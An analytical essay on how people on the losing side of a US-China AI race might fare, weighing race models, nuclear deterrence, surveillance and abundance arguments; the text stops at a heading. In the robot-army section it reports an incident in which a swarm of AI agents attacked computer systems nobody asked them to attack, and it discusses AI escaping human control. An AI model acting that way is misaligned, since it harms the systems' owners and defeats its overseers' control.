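# How bad life would be for the losers if a rival gained dominance through AI

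## What losing an AI race means and why its badness matters

An AI race is a competition, usually between states, to be the first to build very advanced artificial intelligence. The goal may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both as signs that the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States, though they doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

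The usual argument for racing, as the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums it up, is that if we don't build it, they will. This argument also assumes that their having it would be very bad for us, which people who make the argument tend to treat as obvious. When campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). That leaves open what China would do with the advantage, and to whom. A schoolteacher in the losing country might end up dead, or destitute, or richer than she is today under a government she cannot vote out. The case for taking risks to avoid losing is much stronger in some of these futures than in others.

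### How AI could bring dominance

Dominance means that one state or group can impose its will on all others without effective resistance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a closely related term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Neither term implies that the holder has conquered anyone or intends to.

A rival seeking dominance by military means would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. A country that can absorb a first strike and still hit back is very hard to coerce, and it protects that ability largely by hiding its launchers on submarines and trucks. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite worry that advanced AI could find and destroy those launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Others fear that it could help an attacker invent new biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical.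 He thinks countermeasures could protect a deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead before it gives much advantage. Rendall and colleagues do not claim to know whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and they compare speculating about it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

A country might also gain dominance without fighting, if AI let its economy outgrow all the others. A third possibility is control of key inputs, over which something like a contest is already under way. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. The United States also restricts the export of such chips to China. A state that controlled the chips, the data centres and the electricity to run them could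 decide who else got to use advanced AI.

It is quite possible that nobody reaches dominance by any of these routes. If the side that is behind catches up within a year, it will only have been a runner-up, which is much less frightening than being dominated.

### Who the losers are

The losers are the people whose state or bloc is behind when a rival gains dominance. They include far more people than the defeated government, and there is no reason to expect them all to share the same fate.

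Rulers and senior officers have the most to fear, since a victor that wants obedience has an obvious motive to remove them. Ordinary soldiers may die if the contest comes to fighting, but otherwise they may go home. What happens to civilians depends on what the victor wants from them, if anything. A government allied with the losing power might share its treatment or might change sides in time to avoid it. People in countries that never had a chance of winning, such as Kenya or Peru, would live under a foreign power's dominance whichever side won, so if the "wrong side" wins, they lose only the difference between the two.

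These distinctions matter because rulers decide whether to race. A government that judges defeat by the threat to its own survival will think defeat is worse than many of its citizens have reason to think.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that even a superintelligence under full human control could concentrate power enough to destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. If they are right, citizens of the winning state might also have no say in how they are governed, and the gap between winning and losing would be smaller than it looks to defence planners.

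It also helps to distinguish a war over AI dominance from life under the victor. States have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, and Rendall and colleagues think nuclear powers might risk it again, although they see reasons for doubt. People killed in such a war would be casualties of the race, but we could infer little from their deaths about how a victor would treat the survivors.

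### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes the badness of losing in a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because differences in capability far outweigh anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

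In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, an AI disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper excludes values of *e* above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Now let one team trim its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, since otherwise a rival with the same safety level would have won and left the team with 1 − *e* in place of 1. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has just added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, that is, when *se*/μ = 1/*n*. So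 in equilibrium:

*s* = μ/(*en*) if μ is less than *en*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of one half, and therefore an even chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same two teams take full precautions, but with five teams the risk of disaster is still 60%. Enmity also reduces safety when all teams can see each other's capabilities. The leading team's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that dreads losing needs a larger lead before it will slow down.

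Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoff for a safe loss at 1 minus enmity (η) but let luck affect who wins. They describe enmity as the opportunity cost of losing. It can be high because the states are bitter rivals. They presume, for example, that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Enmity can also be high because the technology adds so much capability that coming second is dangerous. They expect little corner-cutting over a new fighter jet, even between enemies, because the jet would not add that much. In their model, higher enmity often makes states less careful and never makes them more careful.

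*Safety Not Guaranteed*, Trager's paper with Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, also covers the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile laggard that is not far behind will take the risk.

Enmity in this sense includes rivalry, fear for national security, and perhaps wounded prestige, as well as anything that would happen to the people on the losing side. A government could have a high *e* while most of its citizens had a low one.

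### How much turns on one number

In an invented case on the same scale, a state that races has a 50% chance of winning, and racing carries a 20% risk of disaster whoever wins. If the state concedes, its rival wins at a more careful pace and the risk of disaster falls to 5%. Racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*/2), because there is an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, in which case the state is equally likely to win and get 1 or lose and get 1 − *e*. Conceding is worth 0.95 × (1 − *e*).

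| Enmity (*e*) | Value of racing | Value of conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

Racing is the better choice only if *e* is above about 0.27. Two advisers could agree on every probability in this example and still give opposite advice, because one thinks life under the rival would be tolerable and the other does not. The threshold would drop to 0.1 if racing carried a 10% risk of disaster, and rise to about 0.42 if the risk were 30%. Better estimates of the risks would help the advisers set the threshold, but they would still need to know whether *e* is above it.

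The models cannot help with that because *e* is one of their assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues draw their graphs for enmities of 1 and 0.5, and Emery-Xu and colleagues run most of their simulations at 0.9, all well above 0.27. It is reasonable for a model to use illustrative values, but neither paper derives them from evidence about how the losers would live.

The value of *e* depends on how losing compares with victory and disaster, not on how it compares with the present. Imagine a citizen who scores human extinction at 0, her present life at 50, life under the rival at 70 and life after her own side's victory at 100. Her *e* is the drop from winning to losing divided by the drop from winning to disaster, which is 30/100, or 0.3. That is just enough to favour racing in the example, even though she expects to be better off after losing than she is now. So a case for racing may require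 only that victory be much better than defeat, even if defeat would not be terrible. That is a weaker reason to risk extinction than most people who talk about the race seem to have in mind.

The value assigned to disaster also matters. Roussel and colleagues value a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. *W* reflects hostility, how far the benefits spill over to the loser, and how fast winning turns into military power. They value an uncontrolled superintelligence at −*C* and let *C* exceed 1, so catastrophe can be worse than a safe win is good. On the earlier scale, *e* equals *W*/(1 + *C*). Even if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), *e* is only 0.25 when *C* is 3, slightly below the threshold in the example.

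The formulas also show how much a milder defeat would change each state's choice. For two evenly matched states, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and little uncertainty about the technology, each prefers to pause if its rival pauses once *C* passes about 1.6 when *W* is 1, or about 0.8 when *W* is 0.7. If the rival is racing, *C* has to pass roughly 8.9 when *W* is 1, or 5.9 when *W* is 0.7. Believing that defeat would be bearable therefore makes it easier to pause, but it may not be enough when the rival is racing.

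### What defeat might consist of

The losers of an AI race might face any of four outcomes. The victor might kill them, either while winning or afterwards. It might subjugate them, keeping them alive under coercion and without rights. It might leave them unconquered but poor, shut out of the new technology and the markets that depend on it. Or they might live in greater material comfort than today but be politically subordinate, meaning that their own political community could not make, contest or reverse the decisions they live under. These outcomes could be mixed, and different groups of losers could face different ones.

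Being killed by a rival is as bad for the person who dies as being killed in an AI disaster, so her *e* is about 1. Someone who also cares about the rest of humanity would put it lower, because the victors survive. The value of *e* for a rich but subordinate life is much harder to estimate. A person who cares mainly about health, safety and income might put it near 0, while one who values self-government highly could put it well above 0.27.

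Some of the disagreement is about what a victor would do: whether a dominant power would have any reason to kill or coerce people who could no longer threaten it, and whether its wealth and technology would reach them if it left them alone. The rest is about what makes a life go well: how bad it is to be far poorer than others when one has everything one needs, how much a say in government matters to people who are otherwise comfortable, and whether some lives are worse than no life at all. Past conquests provide evidence about how a victor would behave, but it is less clear that historical evidence could show how much well-fed subjects should mind their position.

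## The case that defeat means subjugation or death

Three writers supply most of the argument that the losers would end up subjugated or dead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of it in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). If America and its allies lose the race to superintelligence, he writes, "we risk it all." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last, though he was not writing about an AI race. In a passage he quoted on Econlib, he put the chance that such a government would emerge in the next thousand years and then survive for at least a thousand more at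 5%, and admitted that this involved guesswork.

Their arguments form a sequence. A lead in AI lets one state disarm the others. The victor then uses automated surveillance to find people who object, and automated police and soldiers to suppress them, so its ruler no longer depends on human officers who might refuse an order. Because he doesn't have to fear a revolt, he has no reason to offer his subjects anything. For the schoolteacher in the losing country, this could mean a foreign government that reads her messages, decides what she teaches and sends a machine to arrest her if she objects. If the victor dominated the whole world, she would also have nowhere to flee.

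The sequence could break down at any of these steps, and some of the steps have much better support than others.

### How a lead could disarm the loser

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night. They could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would build the weapons factories, and the leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year.

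Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defenses, and the American-led coalition had roughly the same number of troops. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI were improving itself very quickly.

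The Gulf War is good evidence that a large technological lead wins battles, but weaker evidence of what the winner does afterwards, because a state that can defeat another with few losses still has to decide whether to govern it. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and then left Saddam Hussein in power, although the United States returned to remove him twelve years later.

Amodei compares a war between a country without powerful AI and one that has it to a war between mice and humans. He returned to the subject in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls on AI companies to slow down. He argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would put projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". He gives AI-driven drones as an example.

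Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, quotes that passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and complains that it leaves out most of the argument. A country could have the best AI model and still be behind in robotics or cyber defence. It could also lose its lead with the next model release. And drones need minerals, factories, electricity and trained military units, which a high benchmark score does not provide. Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep up with China, but doubts that being somewhat behind would put it at China's mercy.

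Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that superintelligence would design the factories and robots would build them. But this takes time, which the side behind could use to catch up or to steal what it needs. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that stealing the key secrets from American laboratories would be easy. Amodei replies that a lead in AI could keep growing, since each generation of AI helps to build the next. He also thinks that defences against drones, hacking and propaganda will work only for a country whose own AI is about as good as the attacker's. If he is right about both, a small lead could turn into dominance. If AI progress is slower, or if physical production holds it back, the loser is more likely to end up merely in second place.

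### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Aschenbrenner is among those who expect AI to defeat nuclear deterrence. He imagines better sensors, millions of mouse-sized drones that could sneak in and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, are more sceptical. In *Foreign Affairs*, and then on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, they argued that deterrence limits what anyone can force a nuclear power to do. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters over which Russia would risk nuclear war, such as its territory and the survival of its government. Subjugation would threaten both, so a working deterrent ought to prevent it,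 even if the victor could still bully the loser over trade or distant allies.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to get around a deterrent: destroy every weapon in one strike, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or build a missile defence that stops whatever is left. Submarines make the first very hard, because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might pick out a submarine's faint trace by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes. The defender could then jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

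An attacker would also have to find all the submarines at once, because one that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads. Lalwani asks listeners whether a president would stake his country on an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s. The United States did not strike then, which suggests that a temporary advantage may not be enough to tempt a cautious government.

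Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike practical, after which the defender would be at the attacker's mercy. Manuel Galileo argues in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that long-range conventional weapons are already reducing confidence that nuclear forces would survive an attack. But Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites Edward Geist's suggestion that AI, which he calls a "fog of war machine", may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is looking.

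The disagreement is largely about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume the defender has time to respond to each new method of detection, though they accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. Aschenbrenner assumes the defender will not have time. The answer depends on how quickly AI would find new ways to hunt submarines and how quickly others would notice, which nobody can determine by studying today's submarines.

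Amodei also replies that a country might be able to take over others with surveillance and propaganda alone, without having to find their submarines. There might then never be a moment when the victim could see what was happening and threaten a nuclear response. But Amodei does not explain how foreign propaganda would bring a hostile country under control without its government noticing. He presents this as a possibility and says that the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. That is a reasonable attitude to national defence, but it gives little reason to think that the loser would probably be disarmed.

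Even a secure deterrent would protect only some of the losers, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. If China gained dominance and America's nuclear-armed submarines stayed hidden, Americans might be safe from occupation. Filipinos would have to hope that the United States would still risk nuclear war to defend them, and Kenyans and Peruvians would not have even that hope.

The argument that states should race because deterrence is weak also has a problem. An article in Lawfare points out that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI does threaten deterrence, states that fear losing their ability to retaliate will take dangerous steps to keep it, whoever is ahead. So losing is most frightening if AGI threatens deterrence, but the race is also more likely to end in nuclear war in that case.

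### Finding dissent with automated surveillance

A victor that disarmed the loser and decided to rule it would need to know who was likely to resist. East Germany's secret police needed tens of thousands of officers and well over a hundred thousand informers to watch a country of about 16 million, partly because people had to listen to the tapes, and they still missed a great deal.

Amodei thinks that powerful AI could break into almost any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. It might then list everyone who disagreed with the government on some issue, including people who had never said so outright. Aschenbrenner adds that AI systems could assess each citizen for disloyalty, with nearly perfect lie detection. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 policy paper, *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, that governments will soon be able to use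 AI to repress citizens "at unprecedented scale" (quoted in Backer, 2026).

This is probably the best-supported step in the sequence. It requires only cheaper and better analysis of information that phones and cameras already collect. China has used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the north-west of the country. Aschenbrenner mentions phone tracking, DNA databases and facial recognition, along with the older method of recruiting people to inform on their neighbours. Lie detection is more doubtful, because it works only if lying leaves a reliable sign, and Aschenbrenner gives no reason to think it does.

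Amodei also expects propaganda to become much more powerful. He thinks a personalised AI agent that had known someone for years might be able to talk them into almost any ideology, and that this could work on many people, perhaps most. He points to users who have fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while talking to them. These cases show that AI can have a strong hold on some people, but not that a government could choose what most people believe, especially if they knew the agent worked for a foreign conqueror. If it did work, many of the subjects would say they were content, which would make it a strange kind of subjugation.

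### Soldiers who cannot refuse

A government that has identified its dissidents still needs people to arrest them, guard the prisons and, if necessary, fire on crowds. Amodei argues that this reliance on people restrains today's autocracies, because people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. A government with automated weapons would not face that constraint. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and then follow every citizen around. Aschenbrenner writes that a leader could program a robotic army and police force to be perfectly obedient, which would end coups and popular uprisings.

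Automating armies would remove whatever protection the conscience of soldiers now gives people. Soldiers have sometimes refused to shoot, and governments have fallen as a result. But this restraint has often failed. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century and had no trouble finding people to do the killing.

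An army of machines might matter more for foreign subjects than for the ruler's own. A state that occupies a large country with human soldiers has to pay them, rotate them home and answer to the families of those who die. Machines would make a long occupation much easier to sustain, and so remove one of the main reasons for leaving.

All this assumes that the AI will obey whoever deploys it. Bauschard accuses Amodei of warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that the same AI will obey the state. *We Must Pace the Frontier* itself gives a reason to doubt that assumption, describing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A dictator whose AI army behaved that way would have to worry about losing control of it.

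Amodei is not quite as inconsistent as Bauschard suggests. He says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they would be able to dominate democracies. So he thinks a Chinese lead would be bad either way. But the two outcomes differ for the losers. If the victor cannot control its AI, everyone, including the victor, may suffer the same disaster. A lasting regime of robot police requires someone to have solved the control problem well enough to trust machines with weapons for decades.

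### Would a regime that represses at home rule abroad?

There is much less evidence that a victor would want to do these things to foreigners than that it could.

Amodei worries about the CCP because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. But he also says the people most likely to suffer from its AI-enabled repression are the Chinese themselves. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is a strange basis for an arms race, because authoritarianism is a way of treating one's own citizens and an authoritarian country does not necessarily threaten anyone else.

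This is logically right. Some brutal governments show little interest in their neighbours, and democracies have invaded and colonised other countries. Showing that losing the race would be terrible for Americans or Peruvians requires some evidence about how the CCP behaves outside China, or a reason to think that its behaviour would change.

Aschenbrenner points out that the CCP has crushed a free Hong Kong, talks of taking Taiwan by force and "reeducating" its people, and seeks a world order centred on China. Its police have also called in families whose children attended protests overseas. These are good reasons for people in Taiwan and for Chinese exiles to fear defeat. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, because the CCP regards Taiwan and Hong Kong as parts of China, and pressing exiles to keep quiet about China does not show that it wants to govern the countries they live in.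 Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the CCP's intentions, and says it might "behave responsibly on the international stage" and leave other countries alone.

The Chinese government rejects the accusation. After Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The denial is weak evidence, because a government that did intend to dominate the world would be unlikely to say so.

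A better reply to the critics is that China's past restraint may only reflect what it could get away with. Arjun Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* disputes the idea that the CCP is bent on world domination. One response in the discussion of it is that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence, and could take over the world easily and with almost no downside, of course it would. Ambitions tend to grow with opportunities. But this argument applies to rulers in general, so if it is sound, people in other countries have reason to fear a dominant United States as well.

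Even a state with no desire for empire would probably want to keep a monopoly on superintelligence, if only to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI or a new kind of weapon. To do this, it would have to control chips, data centres and laboratories in every other country. Aschenbrenner's own plan for an American victory would seek such control through a deal, which the United States would offer to China and other adversaries once it was clearly going to win. They would accept non-proliferation and safety rules, and in return the United States would stay out of their internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

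A Chinese victor might want the same arrangement. The losers would lack control over one very important technology, and their governments would know that they could not refuse. This would be real subordination, but far less intrusive than robot police in every town. The victor would need to inspect data centres, but would have much less reason to care what a schoolteacher said to her class. The danger would grow if the technology became so cheap that anyone could misuse it from home, because it would no longer be enough to monitor governments and companies.

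### When mass killing becomes possible

A victor could kill on a huge scale as soon as it had disarmed the loser, without waiting for surveillance or a robot police force. Aschenbrenner mentions biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups, such as "anybody but Han Chinese", and mosquito-sized drones that could carry poison to every member of an enemy nation. Amodei also thinks advances in biology may make it possible to attack people of a specific ancestry.

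For decades, nuclear powers have been able to kill most of the population of a non-nuclear country. Weapons developed with AI would let a dominant power kill selectively, without ruining the land or poisoning its own people. A lead large enough to disarm a nuclear rival would also remove the fear of retaliation. Surveillance would make it harder for victims to hide, and with automated forces, only a few people would have to agree to the plan.

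Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe how a dominant state could exterminate a people, but neither explains why it would want to when that people could no longer threaten it.

The leading state might exterminate the losers because it feared they would recover. This motive is most plausible just before its dominance is secure, when it still has something to fear and not much time. Afterwards it would have easier ways to keep the losers weak, such as controlling their chips and watching their laboratories. It might want their land or resources, although a state with superintelligence could probably get most of what it needed by other means. Or its ruler might hate them. Security and wealth would not remove that motive, and there is no way to rule out a ruler who would act on it. But Aschenbrenner and Amodei give no evidence that the CCP wishes to exterminate Americans or Europeans, and most governments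 with the power to exterminate a weaker people have not tried.

Aschenbrenner describes a more specific threat, in which drone swarms could instantly kill every opposing leader and official, along with their families. This threat might force a government to surrender without a war, but only if those who surrender are allowed to live. Officials would therefore be in greater danger than ordinary people, especially if they held out.

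The historical death tolls that make totalitarian victory look so deadly also need careful interpretation. Aschenbrenner quotes estimates that 40 to 80 million people died under Mao Zedong from starvation, persecution, prison labour and executions. Nearly all of them were Chinese, and a large share starved in a famine that Mao's economic policies caused. Mao did not intend the famine, but people who could see that his plan was failing were too frightened to stop him. Losers under an unaccountable foreign ruler might be more likely to die from failed policies like these than in a planned extermination, particularly if the ruler did not need their work.

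### A ruler with nothing to fear

Rulers have usually had to bargain with at least some of their subjects. They need people to pay taxes, fight wars and keep the trains running, and they know that people may revolt if they become desperate enough. If machines do the policing and much of the work, a ruler no longer has to bargain, because his subjects have nothing to withhold.

He would not necessarily treat them badly. Much repression is defensive. Governments censor newspapers and jail opposition leaders because they fear losing power, and these measures are expensive and unpopular. A ruler who could not possibly lose power might not mind if people complained. He might even enjoy being popular, and superintelligence would let him be generous at little cost to himself.

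China's history offers some support for this. Caplan notes on Econlib (2005) that after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy. The CCP kept its monopoly on power, and hundreds of millions of people became much better off.

But the relaxation came after Mao died. He had faced no serious organised opposition since the early 1950s, yet he went on to launch the Great Leap Forward, which led to the famine, and then the Cultural Revolution. The CCP was not close to losing power in the 2010s either, when it put about a million Uyghurs in camps. One could reply that none of these rulers was *completely* secure. Mao feared rivals inside the party, and the CCP feared separatism and terrorism. A ruler with a perfectly obedient army might have no such fears. No such ruler has existed, so we have no precedent for how one would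 behave.

I would expect him to keep the surveillance anyway, because it makes him safe. He could relax the punishments and let people say what they liked, and still be able to punish them if he changed his mind. His subjects might have quite a pleasant life, but it would depend on his staying lenient.

Caplan instead asks how long such a regime could last. Hitler's Reich survived less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that most totalitarian states have ended through war, resistance or a failed succession. Caplan thinks succession matters most. The regime has to keep finding new leaders who believe in it, but as long as freer countries exist, potential leaders can see the alternative and lose faith in the regime.

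Global dominance would remove some of these weaknesses. No foreign army could overthrow the victor, and if it had imposed its system everywhere, people would have no freer country to compare it with. Automated forces would suppress resistance. The ruler would still die unless his scientists found a way to prevent it, and his successor would inherit the machines but might not share his beliefs. Deng's reforms began with a change of leader, and a new ruler might make similar reforms. The first ruler could try to prevent this by giving the machines instructions that no successor could change.

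The possibility of permanent tyranny greatly increases what future generations could lose, but it makes the prospects of people alive when the race ends only somewhat worse. A woman who is 40 when her country loses would spend most of her remaining life under a regime that lasted thirty years, and she would die long before the end of one that lasted a thousand.

### What could happen to the winner's own citizens

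If these tools work, a government will be able to use them on its own citizens too, and more easily, because it already controls the police, telephone networks and identity records at home. Amodei accepts this, and ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the CCP, among the actors that worry him. He also lists AI companies, which he admits is awkward because he runs one. Democracies have safeguards against turning the army on their own citizens, but these partly depend on the large number of people who would have to take part, and with AI a handful might be enough. He therefore wants democracies to rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and to be extremely careful with autonomous weapons.

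The LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* similarly argues that automated surveillance and coercion could entrench whoever holds power in Beijing or Washington. Amodei worries that even without a single winner, the world could split into several autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for the others to conquer and each able to repress its own people. Caplan thinks that people who look to a world government to protect humanity from global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for totalitarianism. A victorious democracy that policed AI everywhere would have some of the powers of a world government, and its citizens would have to trust every future leader with those powers.

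This affects the case for racing because enmity, the *e* of the race models, depends on the gap between winning and losing. Suppose a citizen considers subjugation as bad as an AI disaster and scores both at 0. She scores a free life after her own side's victory at 100, and life under a rival that mostly leaves her alone at 90. If defeat could not lead to subjugation, her *e* would be 0.1. It rises above 0.27, the threshold for racing in the earlier example, once she thinks the chance that defeat leads to subjugation is greater than about 19%. So she could think a victorious rival would probably mostly leave her alone and still have reason to race.

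Now suppose she puts the chance of subjugation after defeat at 30%. Losing is then worth 63 to her and her *e* is 0.37, which favours racing. But if she also thinks there is a 15% chance that victory would lead to an equally bad dictatorship at home, winning is worth only 85. Her *e* falls to 22/85, or about 0.26, and racing is no longer quite worth the risk, even though she fears the rival as much as before.

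## The case that the losers would be rich but not self-governing

Some people take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner and Amodei do and still think the losers could live quite comfortably. They expect AI to make the winner so rich that a negligible share of its wealth would give the losers more than they have ever had. A schoolteacher in the losing country could not vote out her rulers, but she might have excellent medical care, a bigger house and no need to work.

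### A small share of an enormous output

The engineer Eric Drexler made the argument at a London conference in his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He asked whether people would still have reason to fight over resources if there were suddenly a thousand times as much to go round. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, the economic term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

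Drexler begins with two parties dividing a fixed amount, then lets the total grow by half. If one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up much poorer than before. But if the total grows 1,000-fold, one party can take 90% and still leave the other far richer than before.

Suppose two equal blocs share an output of 1, so that each starts with 0.5. The table shows each bloc's new income as a multiple of its old one.

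| Total output | Winners' share | Winners' income | Losers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 90% | × 2.7 | × 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 50% | × 1,000 | × 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | × 1,800 | × 200 |
| 1,000 | 99% | × 1,980 | × 20 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | × 1,999 | × 1 |

If total output grows from 1 to 1,000 and the losers' share falls from 50% to 1%, their income rises 20-fold, from 0.5 to 10, while the winners' income rises 1,980-fold. The losers' share would have to fall to 0.05% before they were no better off than today.

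Drexler also thinks that huge growth would make winners less greedy. In a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he measures well-being on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of income counts the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. An equal split of the 1,000-fold output gives each bloc about ten doublings, and taking 99% adds only one more. When output grows by just half, an equal split gives each bloc about 0.6 of a doubling and taking 90% gives 1.4, so taking the larger share more than doubles the gain.

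Trying to take the larger share might also start a war. Suppose a war would leave the greedy bloc no richer than it is today. With 1,000-fold growth, going for a 99% share makes sense only if the chance of war is below about 9%. With 50% growth, going for a 90% share makes sense up to a chance of about 59%.

This gives rivals a good reason to agree on a division before either has won, but it gives a winner much less reason to share afterwards, because a dominant bloc no longer has to worry that the losers will fight. The losers would then depend on what the winner wanted to do.

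The logarithmic scale also means that enmity (*e*) can stay high even if the losers become much richer. A 20-fold rise in income is about 4.3 doublings, while being on the winning side would have brought nearly 11. Suppose the schoolteacher thinks that staying alive on her present income, rather than dying in an AI disaster, is worth as much as 20 doublings. Her *e* is then 6.6/31, or about 0.21, which is below the 0.27 that favoured racing in the earlier example. If she thinks it is worth only ten doublings, her *e* is about 0.32 and she should want to race, although she expects defeat to make her 20 times richer. This calculation takes the scale very literally. As Drexler points out in his essay, people can get enough of some things, and if defeat would still leave her with everything money could buy her, the gap would hardly matter.

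### How soon the losers would be rich

Drexler chose 1,000-fold growth as an illustration. It amounts to about ten doublings, and what it means for people alive today depends on how long those take. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) notes that world output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. At that rate, ten doublings would take about 350 years. The paper also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that AI as capable as a person could bring a doubling every year or even every month. The schoolteacher would then wait a decade at most.

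To be no worse off, the losers need a share of output equal to their old share divided by the factor by which output grows. If output grows only tenfold, losers who start with half of it need 5% to stay as rich as they are today, and with 1% they would be 80% poorer. The argument from abundance is therefore much less comforting if AI speeds up growth only moderately, at least for people who are already adults.

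How well the losers would live also depends on how rich they were to begin with. By Bostrom and colleagues' figures, world output in 2017 was about $11,000 a person. If output were 1,000 times higher and the winner gave away 0.1% of it, divided equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $11,000 a year. That would make most Kenyans much richer, but an American schoolteacher who had lost her job to a machine and had nothing else to live on would have a much lower income than before. If the winner gave away 1%, each person would get about $110,000 a year, and she would be better off too.

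### Why a winner might share

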